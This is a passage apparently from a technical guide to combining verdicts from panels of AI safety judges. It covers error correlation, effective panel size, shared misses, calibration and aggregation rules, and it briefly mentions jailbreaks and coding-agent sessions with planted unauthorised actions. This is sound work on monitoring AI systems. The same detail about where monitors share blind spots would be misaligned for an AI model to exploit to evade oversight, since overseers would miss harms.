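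Some practical evidence suggests that modelling the skew helps. *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting* (Van Eijk, 2025) combines analysts' forecasts of company revenue. A model whose error distribution corresponds to lin-lin loss did better than one with normal errors, both at predicting whether revenue would beat the analysts' average forecast and at coming closer to actual revenue than that average. Van Eijk estimated the asymmetry from the data rather than from the costs of the two errors, so the result supports accounting for lopsided errors in general but is only indirect evidence about weights chosen for a 4-to-1 cost ratio.

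The main obstacle for safety panels is a lack of data. To learn that a judge resembles Judge A, an operator needs examples of its rare large underestimates, but labelled collections contain few severe harms that a judge rated as mild. The best weights may also shift over time. *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions* (Grolmusz, 2023) studies weights that depend on the state of the economy, since a forecast that does well in a boom may do badly in a recession. Likewise, a judge that does well on ordinary traffic may do badly during an attack, and weights fitted to ordinary traffic would then favour the wrong judge.

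### Inferring the costs from past forecasts

An operator that can't state the costs of its errors might try to infer them from its past behaviour. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002) presents a way to do this for economic forecasters.

The simplest version reverses the lin-lin formula. The outcome falls below a forecaster's best forecast with frequency *a*/(*a* + *b*). If reviewers assign a severity to each message and investigators later settle on a lower one in 80% of cases, the reviewers are acting as though underestimates were four times as bad as overestimates.

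They might also just be poor judges of severity. Elliott and colleagues add a test to tell these explanations apart. If the forecasts are rational, no information the forecaster had at the time should predict on which side of the forecast the outcome will fall. They applied the test to International Monetary Fund and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries, and found that allowing for asymmetric costs can significantly change the conclusion about whether the forecasts are rational. Forecasts that look irrational under squared error may be sensible for an organisation that considers one kind of error worse than the other.

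The estimate depends on the assumed form of the cost. Elliott and colleagues also consider "quad-quad" loss, in which the cost grows with the square of the error but at different rates on the two sides. Suppose eight of ten forecasts are 1 point too high and two are 4 points too low. Under lin-lin loss, the estimate depends on the share of forecasts that are too high, which is 80% and implies a cost ratio of 4 to 1. Under quad-quad loss, it depends on the share of the total error that comes from those forecasts, which is 8 points out of 16 and implies equal costs.

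Grolmusz, Róbert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe raise a deeper objection to Elliott and colleagues' assumption that the cost depends only on the size and direction of the error. If the cost can also depend on the level of the forecast or the outcome, very different cost functions lead to exactly the same forecasts, so they can't be told apart.

Patton (2017) describes the cost functions that share a given quantile as their best forecast. You can build such functions by stretching the scale before applying lin-lin loss, because stretching doesn't change which outcomes are above the forecast. For example, if the forecast is 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, a true value of 9 might cost four times as much as a true value of 1. Squaring the scale makes it cost 9.3 times as much. Replacing each value *y* with −1/*y*, which keeps the order but compresses the top of the scale, makes it cost less than half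 as much. All three cost functions have the 0.8 quantile as their best forecast, so no record of forecasts and outcomes could show which one the forecaster used.

Grolmusz therefore argues that anyone using the method must justify the assumption that only the error matters. That assumption is hard to justify in safety, because mistaking a 9 for an 8 is probably far worse than mistaking a 2 for a 1. An operator can see from its records how cautious it has been on average, but it still has to decide how bad each kind of harm is.

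Records are more useful for checking whether a panel's caution is consistent. Patton and Timmermann show that the best forecast may be biased, but its one-step errors shouldn't follow a predictable pattern over time. This holds for any cost function that depends only on the error, as long as the variance and shape of the outcome's distribution stay constant. An operator can use a similar check to compare groups of messages. If a panel overestimates severity by 1 point in English and by 3 points in Spanish, and severity is equally uncertain in both languages, a general preference for caution doesn't explain the difference. Either the operator considers errors in Spanish more costly, or the judges are worse at Spanish.

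## Choosing the judgments: different models, paraphrases or repeated samples

An operator can get seven scores for a message by running seven different models, showing one model seven versions of the message, or running one model seven times on the same text. A combining rule treats these three sets of scores alike, but they don't contain the same amount of information. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between scores. If every score is 0.1 too low, the mean is also 0.1 too low.

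*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates four aspects of a judge's reliability: randomness within the judge, systematic bias, sensitivity to prompt wording and settings, and disagreement between models. Repeated samples expose only the randomness. Paraphrases also expose the sensitivity to wording. Different models are trained differently, so comparing their judgments can expose a bias that they don't share.

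### Running one judge again

Other judges besides Gemini 2.5 Pro also change their verdicts between runs at a randomness setting of zero. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models from five families which of two answers to a safety-related prompt was safer, using 2,303 pairs of answers. On a rerun, one Mistral model changed none of its verdicts and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7%. This happens partly because servers process requests in batches and use different computing routines depending on traffic. The resulting tiny numerical differences change a verdict only when the model rates the options almost equally.

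Reruns therefore help mainly with close calls. In the Gemini experiment from *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the average flip rate was 6.4% over all 50 prompts but 32% on the ten whose verdict changed at least once. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun, but it compared two closely matched models, so close calls were probably common. Operators have to measure the flip rate on their own traffic.

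A majority vote over many runs converges on the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose a judge votes "harmful" on 40% of its runs for a harmful message. A majority of nine runs would catch the message only 27% of the time. It's better to use the share of "harmful" votes as a score, which here would be about 0.4, well above the running example's threshold of 0.2.

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested repeated sampling on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They ran eight models, in most cases 20 times per question, and took each model's most common answer. Without reference material, average accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and the share of answers that risked real clinical harm fell from 9.4% to 9.1%, a small improvement for so much extra computation.

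If a judge answers in one word and its provider reveals the probability of each answer, the operator doesn't need to sample it repeatedly. The share of "harmful" answers over many runs only approximates a probability that the operator can read directly. Repeated sampling makes more sense when the provider hides the probabilities, or when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because that reasoning can differ between runs.

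### Rewording the message or the policy

A judge can give the same verdict every time even when that verdict depends on how the policy happens to be written. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge labelled its behaviour unsafe and repeated that verdict on three reruns. Repeated samples would have made this false alarm look certain, but the verdict changed to safe when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception clause to the front of the same policy.

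Many verdict changes in that study were on ambiguous items, where some inconsistency is reasonable. But 15% to 34% of the changes, depending on the model, were on clear cases judged under an equivalent policy. Those figures exclude the reordering test, which might change which rule stands out.

An operator can write several versions of the policy once, check that they mean the same thing, and reuse them on every message. Paraphrasing the message is riskier because each message needs a new rewrite, which can change how harmful the text is. For example, a paraphrase might replace a coded term for a drug with the word's innocent meaning. The judge will correctly give that paraphrase a low score, which lowers the average for a harmful message. Paraphrases are still useful for finding unstable judges, including guard models whose labels flip when only the wording changes.

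### Adding a different model

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested a bias that reruns can't remove. They paired each answer with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. In one example, the chatbot apologizes that it cannot respond, then lists tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copies by a net 97 percentage points. Eight other judges also strongly preferred them, Command R Plus had almost no preference, and Command R preferred the originals by 49 points.

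The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by at most 15 points. Still, a safety filter could rate a harmful reply as safer than it is because the reply opens with an apology.

The researchers then built three juries that decided by majority vote. The most robust jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite biases about which answer came first. It was still somewhat sensitive to answer order and, unsurprisingly, to apologies, which two of its three jurors strongly favoured. Adding a different model helps a panel only if it makes different errors, and the operator has to check this for each bias.

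### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Suppose that the errors of *n* judges all have variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *n* variances of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

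*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five judges with an error correlation of 0.5 have an effective panel size of 5/3, or about 1.7 independent judges. As the number of judges *n* grows, the effective size approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the error correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 it never exceeds two.

| Error correlation *r* | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
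| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Repeated samples tend to belong near the bottom of the table. Their *r* is the share of the error variance that stays the same from run to run. If variation between runs accounts for only a tenth of the error variance, *r* is 0.9 and a thousand runs are worth barely more than one.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that the judgments are accurate.

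Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%.

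The formula describes only the variance of a mean. It leaves out any constant error that all the judges share, and it can't predict how a maximum or a quorum will behave. Suppose that three judges each miss 10 of 100 harmful messages, and that every pair of judges has five misses in common. Those numbers fix the error correlation at 0.44 and the effective size at 1.6, but the misses can still fall in very different ways:

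| Pattern of misses | Missed by all three | Missed by exactly two | Missed by exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in pairs | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| All together or alone | 5 | 0 | 15 |

When every missed message is missed by exactly two judges, a majority vote lets 15 harmful messages through, but flagging on any single vote catches them all. When each one is missed either by all the judges or by only one, both rules let five through.

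*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, pairwise correlations understated by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often all the models failed at once. An operator should therefore count the messages that the whole panel misses as well as calculating *r*.

### What the whole panel misses

Suppose every judge misses the same 5% of harmful messages, giving them the same scores it gives harmless ones. A combining rule uses only the scores, so whether there are three judges or 30, it can't flag those messages without also flagging the harmless messages that have the same scores.

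Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Wind and colleagues looked for the same problem in four fixed panels of three models, each deciding by majority vote. They define a "synchronized failure" as a question on which all three models choose the same wrong option. These failures averaged 5.9% of questions without reference material and 6.5% when the models received text retrieved from a radiology reference site. The panels were more accurate than the average of the 34 models in the study, but on average slightly less accurate than their own best members.

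The highest rate, 9.0%, came from a panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1 that was given retrieved text. The text raised the panel's accuracy from 85.5% to 87.0% but also raised synchronized failures from 7.0% to 9.0%, so more than two thirds of the remaining wrong answers were unanimous. All three models read the same text, which may have led them to the same mistakes. Safety judges that all rely on one summary of a conversation could have the same problem.

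Judges with different designs can also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They collected 84 errors that one such model, Perplexity's Decider, made with high confidence when grading essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. Three ordinary language models graded the same items, and their median answer matched the Decider's wrong answer on 73 of the 84. For a second decision model, Jev, the median matched the wrong answer on 82 of 84.

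Some agreement would occur by chance, because graders often favour the same few grades. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that independent errors would have led the individual language models to repeat the Decider's answer 48% of the time, but the actual figure was 86.5%. Some of the "errors" may be disputed labels, since the human graders were unanimous on only five of the 72 items that several people graded. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about robust judge panels, because a median protects against one odd judge but not against an error that most of the judges share.

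### Models from different companies

Buying judges from several companies is the obvious way to avoid shared errors, and it helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more alike, but so were pairs of accurate models from different companies. (The 60% isn't a value for *r*. When the only verdicts are "harmful" and "harmless", two wrong judges always agree.)

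In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the effective panel size from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult items.

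A lower correlation may also do little to reduce shared misses. If two judges miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful messages, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept. Suppose an operator's current judge misses 10% of harmful messages. If a second judge misses 5% and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, both judges miss 2.5% of harmful messages. If the second judge instead misses 20% and the correlation is 0.1, both miss 3.2%. The more accurate second judge is the better choice here, even though its errors are more correlated with the first's.

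Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with small classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

### When another judgment is worth its cost

An extra judgment is worthwhile when the additional harms it catches, multiplied by the cost ratio, outweigh the additional false alarms and the cost of running it. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) provides numbers for a pair of very different judges, a frontier language model and a separate automatic auditor, which checked 720 replies for an unwanted behaviour. Their error correlation was only 0.10. Flagging a reply when either judge did so raised the share of bad replies caught from 71.6% to 88.0%, but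 it also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 25.3%. (The reference labels came from another automatic judge, so these figures are approximate.)

In that sample, where 31% of the replies were bad, the auditor added 37 correct flags and about 123 false ones, or 3.3 false alarms for each extra catch. Adding it was therefore just worthwhile if a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of replies had been bad, each extra catch would have come with about 150 false alarms. A nearly independent judge can therefore be worth adding for suspicious traffic but raise far too many false alarms on ordinary traffic.

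The three kinds of judgment suit different problems:

- Another sample is usually the easiest to add. It makes sense when a pilot shows that the judge changes its verdict on messages near the threshold. Running it twice and continuing only if the answers differ avoids most of the wasted calls, though it will miss some unstable verdicts.
- Another wording makes sense when reruns agree but equivalent versions of the policy don't. If the versions nearly always agree, one is enough.
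- Another model makes sense when the panel is consistently wrong about some type of message, such as threats in a particular language. The operator should test the candidate on harmful messages that the panel already misses, and on harmless ones that it already allows.

That test can show that one better judge is the best use of the budget. Kohli's panel had nine models, and removing any one of six of them made the majority vote more accurate. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation between the models, and asking them to reason step by step increased it from 0.39 to 0.46.

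### Measuring error correlation

The operator should measure the correlation between judges' errors separately on harmful and harmless messages, because shared errors are misses in the first group and false alarms in the second. For votes, the operator records a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict, computes the correlation for every pair of judges, and averages the results. For scores, the correlation between two judges' errors is the same as the correlation between their scores, because all the messages in a group have the same true label.

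Pooling harmful and harmless messages can create a correlation between judges' errors that exists in neither group. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful messages and flag 40% of harmless ones, with independent errors within each group, their pooled error correlation is 0.12 in a dataset that is half harmful. If one judge instead missed 40% of harmful messages and flagged 10% of harmless ones, the correlation would be −0.12.

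Real judges can also share mistakes much more often in one group than in another. Rao and Callison-Burch took the Decider's six most confident wrong "yes" answers and six most confident wrong "no" answers on a set of health conversations, and compared them with the verdicts of three language models. The models repeated the Decider's mistake in 13 of 18 verdicts on the wrong "yes" answers, but only 3 of 18 on the wrong "no" answers. Twelve items are too few for a reliable estimate, but a pooled figure would not have shown the difference.

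Kohli's estimate of the effective panel size stabilized after about 200 items. A safety panel will probably need more, because Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the items, or 56 to 71 errors per model on 200 items. A judge that misses 5% of harmful messages would make only ten errors on 200 of them, and would need to see about 1,200 to make 60. A sample of 200 is also too small to show that the judges rarely all miss the same message. Even if none of the 200 harmful messages gets past every judge, the true rate could still plausibly be 1.5%.

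The labelled messages must also include some that the panel didn't flag. If reviewers label only flagged messages, the harms that every judge misses never enter the data, and the measured rate of shared misses is always zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that an error common to all judges produces no disagreement, so comparing their scores won't reveal these harms. An operator needs people to review a random sample of allowed messages, and can add attacks written by testers and incidents reported by users.

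Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no labels. They give two models a statement and its opposite, and count how often both models accept both. Each such case is a shared error, because the two statements can't both be true. A safety version could ask whether a message breaks the policy and, separately, whether it complies. The count is only a lower bound on shared error, because the check misses cases where both judges call a harmful message compliant and deny that it breaks the policy.

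## Putting the scores on a common scale

A combining rule treats a score of 0.3 as the same evidence whichever judge returned it, but judges use the scale very differently. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested several guard models, which are language models trained to screen content, on a message containing only a single space. WildGuard gave it a harm score of 0.005, and Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave it 0.71.

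Suppose messages that judge A scores at 0.3 are harmful 40% of the time, and so are messages that judge B scores at 0.7. Both scores indicate a 40% chance of harm, but their average is 0.5. The maximum is B's score, and a quorum that counts scores of at least 0.5 will count only B's vote.

### How much the scales differ

In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models rated 2,904 recorded sessions of AI coding agents on a severity scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had planted failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, in real sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and Claude models low ones. The table shows two of the sessions.

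| | Ran a production pipeline when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | Saved a website token that is public by design |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Opus 4.8 gave the serious failure a 5, while GPT-5.4 gave the trivial one a 5. Rescaling can correct that kind of difference. It can't help with Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 here, because each gave both sessions the same score, and equal scores remain equal after any rescaling.

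Biases in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. GPT-5.5 alone was off by 0.90 points on average, and averaging its scores with Opus 4.8's reduced that to 0.85. Even this small gain may be overstated, because Apollo Research picked the best pair using the same data it used to measure the gain. The reference scores also came from a pipeline of language models, so a judge could do well just by resembling the pipeline. A single judge's average error varied by up to about 0.9 points between types of failure, which suggests that some judges need a separate correction for each type.

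Hu measured the same problem for probabilities. The six general-purpose models in the Safety-Flag benchmark were on average 94% confident in their verdicts and right 74% of the time. (A harm score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "harmless".) The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. It ranged from 13 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B to 37 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's error was almost entirely on harmless items, at 73 points compared with 3 on harmful ones. OLMo's was mostly on harmful items.

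### Fitting a curve for each judge

To calibrate a panel, the operator sets aside labelled messages that were not used to train the judges or write their prompts. Every judge scores these messages, and the operator fits a separate curve for each judge to convert its raw scores into probabilities.

The simplest curve has one parameter, the temperature *T*:

calibrated log-odds = (raw log-odds)/*T*.

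A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. The operator chooses the *T* that makes the actual labels most probable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. Hu fitted temperatures on half the items and tested them on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

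Llama's error was still 12 points after temperature scaling, more than twice any other model's. A likely reason is that its mistakes are one-sided. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct a judge whose 0.5 should be 0.2.

A logistic curve, also called Platt scaling, adds a second parameter that can:

calibrated log-odds = *a* × (raw log-odds) + *b*.

Here *a* corresponds to 1/*T*, and *b* moves every score in the same direction. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.39, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.2. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that if a judge is already calibrated, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its scores don't change.

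Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any stepped curve that never goes down. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it on three models that scored medical diagnoses, fitting one curve per model and criterion to an expert panel's scores. The three models then agreed much more closely. With little data, however, the steps can fit noise in the sample. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, used a logistic curve instead because it had only 60 calibration items. Its calibration error fell to 1.3 points, about 6.5 times lower than before.

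An operator with no labels has fewer options. One is contextual calibration, which measures a judge's response to an empty message and divides that bias out of its other scores. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the average error fell for five of six guard models on user messages but rose for seven of nine on AI replies.

### Checking the curve

The operator then needs to check the calibrated scores on messages that it didn't use to fit the curve. If it has few labeled messages, it can fit the curve on nine tenths of them, check the scores on the remaining tenth, and repeat with a different tenth until it has checked them all.

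In the running example, the band around the threshold of 0.2 matters most. If the scores are calibrated, about 20% of messages scoring near 0.2 should be harmful. A good average across all the bands can hide poor calibration in this one, especially if most messages score near zero.

Fitting a curve can also make the scores worse. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 classifiers on tables of data. Logistic curves improved log-loss, a standard measure of probability forecasts, in only 49.8% of cases, while a related method, beta calibration, improved it in 67.1%. Some of the strongest classifiers seldom benefited from any correction. Safety judges would probably benefit more because they tend to be very overconfident. But calibration isn't enough by itself. In the same experiment, a dummy model that gave every item the same average probability ranked first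 on one calibration measure, although it couldn't tell any two items apart.

A curve that passes the check may still fail on other traffic. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on one small benchmark and applied them to others. WildGuard's average error on user messages fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 points, and the guard model MD-Judge's error on replies rose from 11.4 to 14.5. In a test with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safeguards, WildGuard classified the prompts well but had a calibration error of 34.9 points. Another judge's error was 3 points on replies from one AI model and 30 on replies from another.

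Even the order of the answer options can change how many harmful items a judge misses. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of harmful items that Gemma-2-9B missed in an ethics benchmark rose from 6% to 46%. An operator should therefore recheck the curves whenever it changes a judge, a judge's prompt or the model that the judges protect.

### When harm is rarer in use

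The calibrated scores still need Elkan's correction if the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful, differs between the calibration set and actual use. The correction adds the log-odds of the base rate in use to each score's log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of the base rate in the calibration set. If the base rate is 50% in the calibration set and 1% in use, every score's log-odds falls by 4.6, so a message needs a score of 0.96 before the correction to reach 0.2 after it.

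The operator should fit the curve before making this correction. A language model that has only been prompted has no calibration set, but its scores reflect an implicit base rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains that the correction has to start from that rate, not from the share of harmful items in the training data. Once the operator has fitted the curve on labelled messages, they know the starting rate.

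If the rate of harm in use is unknown, the operator can estimate it from unlabelled traffic. The operator guesses a rate, corrects the scores for it, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that this requires a well-calibrated classifier. When harm is rare, at 1% of messages for example, a slight upward bias in the scores of the harmless 99% could outweigh the signal from the harmful ones, so labelling a random sample is safer if the operator has the resources.

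### Why temperature matters at 0.2 but not at 0.5

Dividing a score's log-odds by a positive temperature doesn't change the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, which stays zero after the division, and every other score stays on the same side of 0.5.

At a threshold of 0.2, temperature scaling can change which messages the system flags. OLMo's temperature of 2.7 turns a raw score of 0.05 into 0.25, so the system flags a message it would otherwise have allowed. At that temperature, any raw score of at least 0.023 reaches the threshold. At Llama's temperature of 9.0, a raw score of four in a million is enough.

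That would flag almost everything, so the operator then has to correct for the base rate. Hu fitted these temperatures on data that was half harmful. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, the correction lowers the 0.25 to 0.003, and the system allows the message again. An operator that corrected for overconfidence but not for the base rate would do worse than one that made neither correction.

With a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling can also look more effective than it is. Pinneri and Louizos report that it cut the rate at which ShieldGemma's labels flipped between paraphrases from 50% to 3% among replies with ambiguous scores (0.25 to 0.75). But scaling changed no verdicts at 0.5, so labels must have flipped just as often overall. The rate fell because scaling moved other replies, which had stable labels, into the ambiguous range.

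Calibrating a single judge doesn't change which messages are flagged if the operator flags a fixed share of them, such as the highest-scoring 1%. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) confirmed this for a similar rule that accepted a fixed share of answers, where logistic curves changed no decision in any of 88 tests. But in a panel, each judge gets its own curve, so calibration can change which message has the highest combined score.

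### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose now that the seven scores in the running example are calibrated. Their average is 0.229, which is above the threshold of 0.2. The alternative is to convert each score to log-odds, average those, and convert back. The seven log-odds are

−2.94, −2.44, −2.20, −1.99, −1.73, −1.39 and 2.20.

Their average is −1.50, which corresponds to a probability of 0.182. The system would flag the message under the first method and allow it under the second.

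Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one judge has the right probability and the operator has no idea which. Averaging the log-odds makes sense if all seven judges are estimating the same log-odds and are equally likely to be too high or too low. In that case, the 0.90 is probably an overestimate, and the six low scores are better evidence. Neither assumption quite fits a panel in which one judge may know a slang term that the others don't, so the operator should check which average comes closer to the actual frequency of harm on past messages.

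Log-odds averaging isn't always the less cautious method. It gives great weight to extreme confidence in either direction, as the table shows.

| Change to the seven scores | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.182 |
| 0.90 becomes 0.999 | 0.243 | 0.304 |
| 0.05 becomes 0.0001 | 0.221 | 0.084 |
| 0.05 becomes 0 | 0.221 | 0 |

The last row is a serious problem. A score of 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so one judge can force the combined score to 0 unless another returns exactly 1, which makes the average undefined. Such scores can be common. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from one guard model, which reasons before answering, were 0 or 1.

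Programmers often replace 0 with a small number, but the combined score depends on which number they choose. In the example, 0.01 gives a combined score of 0.150 and 0.0001 gives 0.084. Taking the number from the calibration data is better. If 2% of the messages that a judge scored 0 were harmful, its 0 should count as 0.02.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too timid

Calibrating every judge doesn't make their average calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average giving positive weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and stays too close to the base rate.

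The average can be too low, as with the two scores of 0.15 that rested on unrelated clues and together implied a 0.37 chance of harm. It can also be too high. Suppose half of all messages are harmful, and two calibrated judges with independent clues both return 0.2. Each score is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, and these multiply to odds of 1 to 16, or a probability of 0.06. But the average is 0.2, so the system flags the message.

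Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, explain this by comparing how much forecasts vary. A calibrated forecaster with no information always gives the base rate, and one with more information moves further above and below it. A forecast that used everything the panel knows would therefore vary at least as much as the forecasts of the panel's best-informed member. An average of the panel's forecasts can't vary more than the most variable member's forecasts, and nearly always varies less. The median tends to have the same weakness.

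"Extremizing" corrects this by moving the combined score further from the base rate:

extremized score = base rate + *α* × (average − base rate), with *α* above 1.

The right *α* depends on how much information the judges share. In Satopää and Ungar's simulation of five forecasters with no shared information, the best value was 5.0, and extremizing cut the squared error of the best weighted average from 0.70 to 0.20. When the forecasters' information overlapped heavily, the best value was 1.3, and the error fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. Safety judges usually read the same text, so most panels are probably closer to the second case. Repeated samples from one judge add no new information, so their average doesn't need extremizing to correct for unshared information.

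The practical gain is therefore uncertain. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which simple averages matched or beat more complex methods despite this flaw.

### Pushing away from the base rate

Forecasters often extremize by moving the average away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. Satopää and Ungar show that this can move the forecast in the wrong direction. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30, the evidence points towards rain and the forecast should go up, but the usual method lowers it because 0.30 is below 0.5.

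When harm is rare, most suspicious messages score above the base rate but below 0.5. Suppose 5% of messages are harmful and the log-odds average is 0.182, as in the running example. On the log-odds scale, doubling that score's distance from the base rate gives 0.49, while doubling its distance from 0.5 gives 0.047. In the second case, the system treats a message with several times the usual risk as about average.

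The second version also lets through messages that the system would otherwise have flagged, because doubling away from 0.5 moves any combined score between 0.2 and 0.33 below the threshold of 0.2. If the judges' evidence was even partly independent, those messages were more likely to be harmful than their scores indicated.

Instead of choosing the direction by hand, an operator can average the judges' calibrated log-odds and fit one more logistic curve to the average, with slope *a* and intercept *b*. An *a* above 1 extremizes the scores, and *b* then sets the point they move away from. Fitting only a temperature forces *b* to be zero, which fixes that point at a probability of 0.5. With *a* = 2, moving away from a base rate of 5% requires *b* = 2.94, and moving away from 1% requires *b* = 4.60, so the operator has to update the curve when the base rate changes. Some rules also add a term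 for the skew of the scores.

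## Averaging the scores: mean, median and trimmed mean

After calibration, the seven scores in the running example are on one scale, but six are still low and one is 0.90. Their mean (0.229) is above the threshold of 0.2, so a system that uses the mean flags the message. The median (0.12) and the trimmed mean without the lowest and highest scores (0.13) are both below the threshold, so a system that uses either one allows it. Which verdict is better depends on how the judges tend to go wrong.

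### How many alarms each rule needs

The table shows what happens as more of the seven judges return 0.90, starting with those that already had the highest scores.

| Judges at 0.90 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Three | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Four | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the mean flags this message on one alarm, the trimmed mean on two and the median on four.

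The mean suits judges whose errors are rarely very large and are as likely to be too high as too low. A single high score adds only 1/*n* of its value to the mean. In the running example, six of the seven scores add up to 0.70, so the seventh has to be at least 0.70 to bring the mean to the threshold of 0.2. If the other six had all been 0, even a score of 1 would have raised the mean to only 0.14. A single score of 1 can outweigh zeros from all the other judges only if 1/*n* is at least 1/(1 + *R*), which means the panel can have at most 1 + *R* judges. With *R* = 4, the limit is five.

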